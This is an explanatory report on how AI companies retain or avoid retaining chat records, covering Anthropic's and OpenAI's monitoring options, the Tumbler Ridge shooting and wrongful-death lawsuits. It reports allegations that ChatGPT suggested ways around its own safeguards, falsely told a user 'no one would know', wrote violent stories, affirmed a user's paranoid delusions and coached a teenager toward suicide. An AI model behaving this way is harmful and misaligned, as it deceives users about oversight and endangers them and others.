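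Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to manage the encryption keys, and whether to have fully automated review, so an investigator who learns that a company uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still has to ask which options it turned on. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and for each time the software reads the data.

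It is less clear how long a customer has to keep the text. Anthropic's announcement refers to a rolling window but doesn't give its length, and The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. The monitoring presumably requires a minimum period, since a window of a few hours would miss most of the patterns Anthropic worries about.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards went into public beta in November 2026. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, was still to come. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

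While they waited, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement, and its real-time classifiers still apply. The arrangement is a little awkward for Anthropic's case, because it had called 30-day retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests, then did without it for some customers for months. Perhaps it judged that large, regulated businesses were unlikely to attack anyone. That would not help much with stolen credentials, since a thief would be using such a business's account.

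### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. The system also looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI said that either the ZDR customer keeps its prompts and the model's replies on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI said its staff have no copy of those keys.

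Even if OpenAI's staff don't have the keys, its software still has to read the conversations to compare them. A customer can confirm that the text has arrived in its own storage, but it is harder to confirm that the software does nothing else with it. Gogia thinks this verification, rather than feasibility, is the difficult part of the design. WhatsApp uses remote attestation to deal with this problem. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that attestation and similar techniques can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone.

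When the software finds a likely risk, OpenAI receives what it calls a safety signal. The signal gives the category of activity and its severity but includes no text from the conversation. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can act on the signal, for instance by restricting the account, but its staff can't look at the conversation to see whether the software was right. A customer who thinks it was wrong can appeal and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

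For example, the software might report a law firm's questions as a possible cyberattack when its lawyers are defending someone accused of hacking. To show that the work was legitimate, the firm might have to disclose the material it chose ZDR to protect. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such designs.

The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies wherever the customer's text is, because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases. The documentation describes keeping the flagged image but doesn't mention keeping the conversation around it.

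OpenAI offers the system to approved enterprise and API customers, who must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. It is not available on ChatGPT's free or paid consumer plans.

OpenAI had promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. According to Convective, the rollout began on September 22. OpenAI has also produced the white paper, and its documentation in November referred readers to an appendix for details.

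By then, OpenAI had given the storage options separate names and added some conditions. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" means the customer stores the text. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps it in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews it "unless required by applicable law". A third option, "Safety Retention", is much closer to Anthropic's 30-day rule, because OpenAI may keep the conversations its classifiers flag and may have people read them.

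OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers. It can also impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity". It has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an innocent business but also warns a guilty one, which could stop before OpenAI starts keeping its conversations.

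### Who can produce the transcript

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Three months later, Anthropic offered its own customers much the same division as OpenAI. The table shows the arrangements as of late November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who has the text after an incident | Who at the AI company can read it | Whom a court could usefully order to produce it |
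|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | The customer, if it kept a log | Nobody | The customer |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days, and the customer if it kept a log | A few approved reviewers | Any of those who hold it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | Nobody | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Nobody | The customer |
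| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Nobody, unless the law requires it | OpenAI, perhaps with the customer's help |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, if a classifier flagged the conversation, and the customer if it kept a log | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI or the customer |

Private Retention is the hardest of these to assess. An exception for legally required review is of little use unless someone can decrypt the logs. If only the customer has the keys, as OpenAI's August post says, a court that wanted readable text would probably have to order both OpenAI and the customer to cooperate. If the customer had lost or destroyed its keys, nobody could read the logs OpenAI held.

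Suppose the woman who takes warfarin had asked about ibuprofen on her pharmacy's website, using an assistant built on a model from one of these companies, and was in the hospital three days later. If the AI company kept the exchange for 30 days, she and her lawyer would have nearly four weeks to ask the company to save the text, or to ask a court to order it saved. If only the pharmacy had stored the exchange, the time they had would depend on its retention policy. A 90-day policy would give them longer than the 30-day rule, but under a two-day policy the text would have been deleted before she was in the hospital.

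She would at least know whom to ask, because she knows her pharmacy, though she may not know which company's model it uses. But the pharmacy is also the business she would probably sue. It would hold the main evidence against itself, and the AI company could not check whether the pharmacy's transcript was complete. A court can order the pharmacy to preserve and hand over its records, and can punish it for destroying them, but only if someone asks in time.

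The AI company could reduce this problem by storing only hashes, as Ojewale and colleagues' audit-trail software does, and checking the customer's copy against them. Neither company's announcement mentions this.

A court might also try to get the text from the AI company. OpenAI could reply, as it did about ChatGPT Enterprise logs in the copyright case, that it does not control text in a customer's own cloud account. The woman's lawyer might answer that a company whose software regularly reads those files has some control over them. That argument looks weak if the customer can block the software at any time, and stronger if blocking it means losing access to the model.

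Even then, a court could demand OpenAI's safety signals, which might show that OpenAI received a high-severity alert about an account on a particular date. Someone suing over a cyberattack could use that alert to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger, although neither side could tell from the signal what the attacker had asked.

A court could presumably order OpenAI or Anthropic to start keeping one customer's conversations. Unlike Meta with Incognito Chat, both companies receive each request in readable form and know which account sent it.

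### Catching an attack and explaining one

The new systems are meant to catch misuse as it happens or soon after. Storing the text with the customer may not hinder this much, provided the software can read it. It might even help in some cases. For example, a bank's own security team knows which employees are running authorized tests, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to find out.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's credentials to attack a third company, the bank has a strong reason to investigate and has the full text. The main danger is that the thief also gets into the cloud account that holds the logs and deletes them. Anthropic would still have had a copy under the 30-day rule.

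This arrangement works worst when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If a firm's managers are using Claude to break into a competitor's network, the alert goes to the firm's own security team. Anthropic's announcement says its staff aren't required to review anything, but doesn't say what, if anything, they learn from an alert. OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity, and could cut the firm off. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could show the police the conversations, and the firm would be unlikely to volunteer them.

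Reconstructing an incident afterward is a different task, and Gogia says Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record, adding that OpenAI never claimed it was. In his view, ZDR moves the work of collecting evidence to the customer. The customer's copy covers only part of what an investigator would need, because the AI company holds the information about changes to the model, classifier settings and the reasons for an alert. An investigator would have to obtain records from both and match them up.

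The alerts are also aimed at a narrow class of harms. Nothing in either company's description suggests that the software would flag a polite but wrong answer about ibuprofen. The woman's conversation would contain no misuse, so it would trigger no alert, and OpenAI would have no reason to keep it under Safety Retention. Anthropic's 30-day rule would have saved it because the rule applied to every conversation. That rule was the only new arrangement that gave investigators a full copy from someone other than the customer, but it required storing a month of everyone's legal documents and medical questions.

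The newer systems may leave investigators slightly better off than ordinary ZDR, though. A business with ordinary ZDR could keep no log, and then nobody had the transcript. The new monitoring needs stored text, so a business that uses it has to keep at least its recent conversations. Some businesses will also have a legal duty to keep logs for longer, whatever their AI provider requires.

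## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: conversations flagged but not reported

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. The victims were her mother and half-brother, five students at the local secondary school, and an educational assistant. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of messages about violence but had not told the police. In this case the conversations survived, and the disputes are about who should have acted on them and who may read them.

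### The flag, the debate and the ban

OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse, including use that might further violence, flagged the account in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the user had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

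At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk" that the user would seriously injure someone else. According to the company's account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the shooter's messages had shown no credible or imminent planning. Someone who fully intends to kill people but won't be ready for months doesn't meet the requirement that the risk be imminent, and the attack came about eight months after her conversations were flagged.

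The government of British Columbia gives a different account of the decision in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. No court has tested that allegation. The chat transcript can't settle it because it doesn't record what OpenAI's employees said to each other. An investigator would need the kind of audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, which covers people's decisions as well as the software's behavior.

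OpenAI closed the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another. A ban applies to an account, so someone who starts a new one can leave behind the history that worried the reviewers. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were excerpts from her chats, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' summary of the article, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), says OpenAI shut down one account because she had asked for advice about mass killings at a real, well-known mall, and that on the second account ChatGPT suggested ways around its own safeguards.

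If that is right, the second account may be more important than the first. Court filings describe advice that ChatGPT gave her on the day of the attack (Owen, 2026, *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*). That advice presumably came through the second account, since the first had been closed for months.

### Three uses of the same record

People can use a stored conversation to notice a danger before anyone is hurt, to decide whether to tell the police, and to work out afterward what happened. To notice a danger, software has to be able to read the text as it arrives, and it helps to have the previous few days for comparison. To decide whether to tell the police, a person usually has to read the messages in context, and the company needs some way to identify the user for a referral. Working out what happened requires the text to survive until somebody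 asks for it, which in this case meant keeping the earliest messages for at least eight months.

Detection worked in June 2025, at least for the first account. The software found the messages and people at OpenAI discussed them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Even so, the employees may have correctly applied a referral rule that was too strict.

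It is harder to know whether a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia states in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". But one more warning might have changed little, because the police already knew the household. They had answered several calls about Van Rootselaar's mental health, the last in spring 2025. At some point they had also seized guns from the home, then returned them after the lawful owner asked.

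The same history also supports the province's position. OpenAI's staff knew the user only through her chats, whereas the police could have read them alongside a record of psychiatric crises and a gun seizure. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns were returned about a month before the shooting. An officer deciding whether to return them might have decided differently with a report from OpenAI on file. That possibility seems a better argument for referral than the idea that police would have foreseen the attack.

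Reconstruction has gone best of the three, although it has been slow.

### Who got to read the conversations

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. By late September 2026, an RCMP spokesman said that investigators had used every available legal process to get information from online platforms, and that every company they had asked had complied. He didn't say directly whether the police had read the ChatGPT conversations.

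Other public bodies had less access to the conversations. When British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's lawsuit on September 21, she said OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history. Three days later, Mother Jones published its excerpts, which came from an anonymous leak. The office of Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had not previously known about the specific conversations in the article, though he had been pressing OpenAI about the case since February.

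By then the province was one of many plaintiffs in California. Families of victims had filed seven lawsuits, and school staff and students filed another 30 in September, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, partly because many witnesses and records are there. Sharma answered that the decision not to report was made in the United States. Both have a point about the evidence, because the police, medical and firearms records are in Canada and the records of what OpenAI's staff decided are presumably in California.

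The chat logs were filed in court under seal, and OpenAI opposed unsealing them. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her reasons. The RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy, though OpenAI had cited its investigation. British Columbia opposed the sealing, though OpenAI had cited the province's privacy law. OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but hadn't shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

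Corley allowed narrow redactions, mainly for conversations about making explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

The order raises different privacy concerns from the copyright case, where the plaintiffs received 20 million conversations from strangers. It covers one person's conversations, which bear directly on the dispute. The user is dead and can't object to the release of her most intimate messages, and Corley noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in them. Other people may still appear in the logs.

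### Two readings of one transcript

Within days, the two sides were quoting the same conversations against each other. In an amended complaint filed on December 8, the educational assistant's husband alleges that Van Rootselaar repeatedly had ChatGPT write violent stories about his wife. He also alleges that when Van Rootselaar talked of attacking a mall, the chatbot replied that it was "not turning you in" and that she could tell it anything and "no one would know". The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) reports these passages and OpenAI's response.

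If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT was wrong about its own record-keeping. OpenAI could read her messages, its systems scanned them, and its policy allowed it to tell the police in some circumstances.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that the messages were violent. In a motion filed on December 6, it argues that the complaints quote selectively, and that in the full version of one quoted conversation ChatGPT refused to engage and "implored" her to get help immediately. A judge or jury can check that claim because the whole conversation exists. If only a few screenshots existed, neither side could show whether the excerpts were fair. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a chatbot might refuse at one point and cooperate at another.

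The company also says that none of her messages to ChatGPT mentioned the school, but she allegedly discussed it on Discord, a chat platform. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy to murder. Their complaint alleges that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations in direct messages on Discord from November 2025 until the day of the attack, and that in January she raised the idea of attacking her old school instead of a mall. According to the complaint, he tried to talk her out of it, but he never contacted the police.

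So the police might have learned from the ChatGPT logs whom to worry about, but perhaps not where to go. The alleged Discord planning also began months after OpenAI's June debate, so the employees could not have found that plan in the messages they had then. This helps OpenAI's case regarding her first ChatGPT account, but not regarding whatever she told ChatGPT in the winter.

### If the chats had been temporary or sealed

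The table compares what happened with two hypothetical cases. In the first, Van Rootselaar uses only ChatGPT's temporary chats. In the second, she uses a chatbot like WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which runs in an enclave and stores nothing.

| Use of the record | What happened | Temporary chats | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flagged the first account and staff discussed it | Probably the same, because OpenAI can read these chats | Software could refuse a request, but no employee would learn of it |
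| Referral | OpenAI decided against it | The same decision, with up to 30 days to read the text | No decision to make, because the company would have no text and no name |
| Reconstruction | The text survived and the court released most of it | Mostly lost, apart from the last 30 days and an accident of timing | Nothing from the company |

The preservation order in the copyright case was not issued with violence in mind, but it happened to cover temporary chats from May to September 2025. If OpenAI complied, a temporary chat from June 2025 should still exist.

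It would not have covered the months that followed. On the day of the shooting, OpenAI's copies of temporary chats would have gone back to about January 11 at best. For each day the company or the police took to save them, another day of the oldest chats would have been lost. The copies would probably still have included the conversation from the day of the attack, but not most of those from the autumn, when prosecutors say the planning began.

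If the service had run in an enclave, the June 2025 flag would have stayed inside the hardware. OpenAI also could not have banned her over the content if the service had used anonymous tokens, as WhatsApp's does.

An enclave might have made no difference to the people who died, because OpenAI could read the June messages and still didn't tell the police. Its ability to read them prevented only her use of one account. An enclave would have made a large difference afterward, because the families and the province would have had no flag, internal debate or transcript to ask about.

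Investigators would still have had plenty of evidence about Van Rootselaar herself, including the Discord messages. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, a notice on a Maryland state website, quotes the RCMP as saying it was thoroughly reviewing her electronic devices. But the Discord messages presumably couldn't establish what the chatbot had advised unless she had quoted it to someone.

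### Lowering the threshold

The comparison changes if providers refer more cases, as OpenAI now says it would. In late February 2026, OpenAI said its recent policy changes would have led it to refer Van Rootselaar's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). It promised to set up points of contact with Canadian police and to use lessons from the case in deciding when to escalate. Solomon still wanted more detail, according to *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026).

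It's easy to write a rule that catches a case you already know about. To judge the rule, you need to know how many other users it would lead a company to report to the police, and how many of those users are dangerous. Christakis writes that the criteria for referrals, their number and their error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

Some invented numbers show why the error rate matters. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a month and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The company reports 90 of them to the police and wrongly reports only one in every 10,000 other users. The police would receive about 10,000 false reports along with the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one report in 100 would be about someone planning violence. Some of the false reports might concern people in crisis who need help, and officers could dismiss others after a quick check. The rest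 would be about novelists, frightened teenagers and people with a dark sense of humor.

A mistaken referral can also do serious harm. Christakis cites both Tumbler Ridge, where the police weren't told until people were dead, and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg in April 2026 as examples of what is at stake when companies decide whether to report a conversation to the police. The danger in a case like Strasbourg's is that armed officers confront someone whose messages to a chatbot may have meant much less than they seemed to.

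Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued against a duty to report in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026). He called the wish to hold someone responsible understandable but argued that making companies liable for what they fail to report would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch their users more closely. A company that can be sued for missing a warning, but faces little or no penalty for a false one, would have good reason to scan and report more. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's former privacy commissioner, fears that governments would also keep finding reasons to demand the data.

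Signal, an encrypted messaging app, takes the opposite approach to ChatGPT. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, has campaigned against laws that would make such apps scan private messages. In March 2026 a podcast from the Centre, *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?*, invited her to explain why that trade might not be worth making. The host pointed out that people are almost certainly doing illegal things on Signal that nobody, including Whittaker, knows about. This is a real drawback, which Signal accepts so that its other users can talk privately.

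Supporters of firmer rules answer that companies already monitor chatbot users' conversations. Taylor Owen, who directs the Centre and advises the Canadian government on online safety, told Osman that they do so without regulation, and that the public doesn't know "how and by whom and under what terms". A legal threshold would at least replace a private one that a company can change whenever it likes. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who sits on the same advisory group, wants chatbots covered by online safety law but says the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly. Companies will share intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion if the threshold is too low, and will miss the next attack if it is too high.

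Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of parliament, has proposed that a judge, rather than a government body, decide whether anyone may access a user's personal information. Fewer people would then have their information exposed by mistake. The process would be slow for an imminent threat, but there was plenty of time to go to a judge after the June 2025 messages.

Transparency, which Geist prefers, looks like the better place to start. OpenAI could publish how many users it refers to the police, how often the police find a real danger, and how many users it considers referring but doesn't, without identifying anyone. Those figures would help a legislature choose a reporting threshold based on more than one terrible case. They would not settle what to do about enclaves, because a duty to report what a company can read gives the company a reason to build a service whose conversations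 it can't read.

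## Lawsuits over deaths and who holds the transcript

Both sides in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits can argue about the conversations because OpenAI still had them. The best-known lawsuits over other deaths linked to chatbots also rely on surviving conversations, but families and prosecutors got the text in different ways, and some relatives have never seen all of it.

### Adam Raine: a history left on a phone

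Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents did not know he was in crisis. They searched his phone after his death and found long conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Public's Radio. They didn't need a court or OpenAI to get the chats, because they were still on his phone.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people who loved him and coached him toward suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

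Both sides cite counts from the transcript. Adam's parents say in their complaint that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to PPC Land. OpenAI responded in a November filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, and it cited messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the product (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

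Both counts could be right, but neither proves much. The main US crisis line has the word "suicide" in its name, so a reply that recommended it by name could have been included in both the parents' count and OpenAI's. The order of the messages matters more, because a suggestion to call for help means little if the next reply undermines it. Only the full transcript can show whether that happened. To judge what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently, a jury would also need evidence about the rest of his life.

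In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until they had a trial judge, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), names the Raine case. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled publicly on whether OpenAI was responsible for Adam's death. More suits have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

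### Sewell Setzer: logs the lawyers could read

Megan Garcia's lawyers obtained her son's conversations on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, but she says she could not read all of them herself. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had been using the service before he died by suicide at 14. In autumn 2024, Garcia sued the company behind it, Character Technologies.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a US Senate hearing in September 2025, and Tech Policy Press published a transcript. Garcia told the senators she had "not been allowed to see my own child's last final words". Futurism's *Safety Last* reported that she said the company had called those messages confidential trade secrets. However, Ars Technica's *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reported that her lawyers had privileged access to all of Sewell's logs.

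American courts often let lawyers see documents that their clients may not see, usually to keep one business from learning another's secrets. A chatbot company has a legitimate interest in hiding the instructions that define its characters, and a large collection of logs might reveal some of them. But a competitor seems unlikely to learn much from one boy's last messages. Keeping those messages from his mother could also make them less useful as evidence, because she might recognize a private joke or a reference to a friend that her lawyers would miss.

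The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and, at least at that stage, rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The case settled in January 2026, so no jury weighed the logs. The public, including other parents whose children used the service, still doesn't know what the complete record would have proved.

### Suzanne Adams: the part her son chose to post

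In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted hours of video showing him scrolling through his ChatGPT conversations, so part of the transcript was public before anyone sued.

Fortune (2025) reports that in his chats, ChatGPT agreed with him that his printer was spying on him, that his mother was watching him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. The public chats don't include any specific conversation about killing her or himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December and said in its complaint that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, adds that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. It also relays an Ars Technica report that the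 company has no clear policy on users' data after they die.

The unpublished chats may contain talk of violence, which would be more important than anything Soelberg posted. If they contain none, even someone who had read every word might not have predicted the killing. The chats he posted are a poor guide to the rest because he presumably picked ones that seemed to confirm his beliefs. OpenAI's refusal is also a poor guide, since a company might refuse out of concern for privacy or because the chats would hurt its defense.

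OpenAI's position is awkward next to its defense in the Raine case, where it insists on a full reading of the chat history. But the cases differ because the Raines already had their son's chats, whereas Adams was not the user of the account in dispute. Giving one person's conversations to another person's estate whenever the estate asked would be careless with everyone's privacy, even if this request was reasonable. A court can order OpenAI to produce the chats and limit who sees them.

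The California coordination order also names the suit by First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Soelberg's estate can at least argue that it stands in the user's place when it asks for his data, but his mother's estate can't and will probably depend on discovery.

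### Florida State University: prosecutors had the logs first

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and injured six. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, was awaiting trial on charges of murder and attempted murder a year later, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into OpenAI. By then, ChatGPT records tied to the shooting had become public, according to WPTV.

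On April 21, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* says that prosecutors had first reviewed the suspected gunman's chat logs. Uthmeier accuses ChatGPT of giving him specific advice that helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replied that the chatbot is "not responsible".

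Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) describes the logs more cautiously, as coming from an account "linked to" the suspect. A transcript doesn't prove who was typing, so prosecutors in Ikner's trial may need records from his devices to connect him to the account. The typist's identity matters less in the inquiry into OpenAI, because ChatGPT's replies are the same whoever asked the questions.

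The logs also leave out most of what the state wants to know about the company. It has subpoenaed OpenAI for information about its policies for training its model to handle threats of self-harm and of harm to others, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). A transcript can show that a reply was dangerous, but investigators would have to look in OpenAI's internal files to find out whether anyone there had foreseen such a reply and tried to prevent it.

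Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI on June 1. The case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Attorney General Uthmeier asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing its technology (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026).

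Private plaintiffs have sued as well. In September OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it had no way to foresee the attack and no legal duty to alert anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the widow of a man who died in the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on either argument seems to have been reported by early December.

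### Context, and the privacy of the dead

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the Raines' complaint used selective portions of Adam's chats that "require more context". This is a fair concern in any such case, because a lawyer with months of conversation to choose from will quote the worst lines, and a reader can't tell from them how the chatbot behaved the rest of the time.

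OpenAI also quotes selectively. It quotes a teenager's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts, using what he told its product in confidence to defend that product. The company acknowledges that its response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It says it limited the sensitive material it cited publicly and gave the court the transcripts under seal.

By December 2025, however, the Raines had chosen to keep only a select portion of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision. Adam's parents, who have the best claim to speak for him, therefore wanted more openness than the company did. They may not know everything he would have wanted to hide, especially from them. But if they accept publication, OpenAI is poorly placed to protect his privacy because it is also the defendant.

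Other people mentioned in the conversations deserve more protection. Soelberg's chats accuse a friend of helping to poison him, and publishing them in full could spread that accusation about a living person who has no part in the lawsuit. Even with the name removed, people who knew them both might still recognize the friend.

The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases required specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and found a "blanket" request especially inappropriate when the press had already published many of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press. Under this sensible approach, a court could hide the friend's name and leave ChatGPT's replies open to the public. Somebody has to read the whole history to do this properly, which is slow but feasible for one user's account.

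These rules govern what the public may see after a lawsuit begins. They do little to help a mother who wants to read her son's chats to decide whether to sue.

### The cases that never reach a court

No publicly reported lawsuit over a death appears to depend on chats that the user had deleted or held in a temporary mode, though such a case may exist without having attracted attention. Even a complete lack of such lawsuits would not show that deaths involving such chats don't happen, because the families would find it very hard to sue.

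Morgan & Morgan, a large plaintiffs' firm, tells parents on its client-recruitment page *ChatGPT Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that chat histories may become some of the most important evidence in a case. The firm warns them not to delete the account, clear browser data or reset a device before they speak to a lawyer, but the child may already have cleared the history.

A family without the transcript needs some reason to suspect a chatbot, and then has to persuade a lawyer to take the case. American plaintiffs normally gain the right to demand a company's records only after they sue, and a complaint without specific allegations may be dismissed before they obtain any. So the family would have to describe what the chatbot wrote before they could get the transcript, and the company may delete its last copy in the meantime.

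The Raine case shows how little time a family can have to request a transcript. Adam's final conversation with ChatGPT was on April 11, 2025. If it had been a temporary chat, OpenAI's 30-day limit would have run out on May 11, two days before the court in the copyright case ordered the company to stop deleting chats. His parents would not have found the conversation in his history, and OpenAI would probably have deleted it before they thought to ask for it.

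Soelberg died in August, while that order was in force, so any temporary chats from his last months might still exist. The best-known disclosure of ChatGPT conversations could not have revealed such chats, because its sample of 20 million excluded temporary and deleted ones, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose chatbots contributed to 100 deaths, and 60 of the people who died had kept their chats while 40 had deleted them or used a temporary mode. If relatives could open the phone in half of the 60 cases, 30 families would have a transcript to take to a lawyer. In the other 40 cases, hardly any would. Nearly all the lawsuits would then involve saved chats, and it would look as though people in danger almost never delete their conversations.

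The known cases probably also overrepresent people who left long histories and young people whose parents could get into their phones. A teenager who worked harder than Adam to hide his distress might also have hidden his chatbot use. Some of the missing conversations would presumably favor the companies, because they would show a chatbot giving good advice to someone who died anyway. The lawsuits can establish that a particular exchange took place, but they are close to useless for estimating how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

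### Liability for a conversation nobody could read

In a section of *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* headed "No knowledge, no liability", Christakis and Swire note that recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend heavily on what the provider knew or should have known. A company that builds an enclave such as WhatsApp's gives up its ability to read the conversations and, in their words, "the capacity to be later found to have known".

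They add that plaintiffs could apparently still argue that the company *should* have known enough to reduce the danger. Plaintiffs can also sue over a defective design under product liability law. The table compares how a family might try to prove each kind of claim.

| Claim | What the family has to show | Evidence if the provider kept a readable chat | Evidence if an enclave erased it |
|---|---|---|---|
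| The company noticed the danger and did nothing | That staff or systems had picked out this user | Flags, review notes and internal messages | Almost none |
| The company should have known of the danger | That it could have foreseen this kind of harm | Complaints, safety tests and similar chats | Complaints, safety tests and similar chats from its other services |
| The design was defective | That the product was unreasonably dangerous and that this caused the harm | The transcript and technical records | Technical records and new tests, but no transcript unless the user kept one |

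Christakis and Swire are clearly right about the first claim. Meta's staff could not debate an Incognito Chat the way OpenAI's staff debated the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But even a company without an enclave can argue that it lacked knowledge. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned, even though his messages passed through its servers in readable form. A company can store billions of messages that no employee has read. When chats are readable, a plaintiff can look for a flag or a review that contradicts the company, and an enclave removes that possibility.

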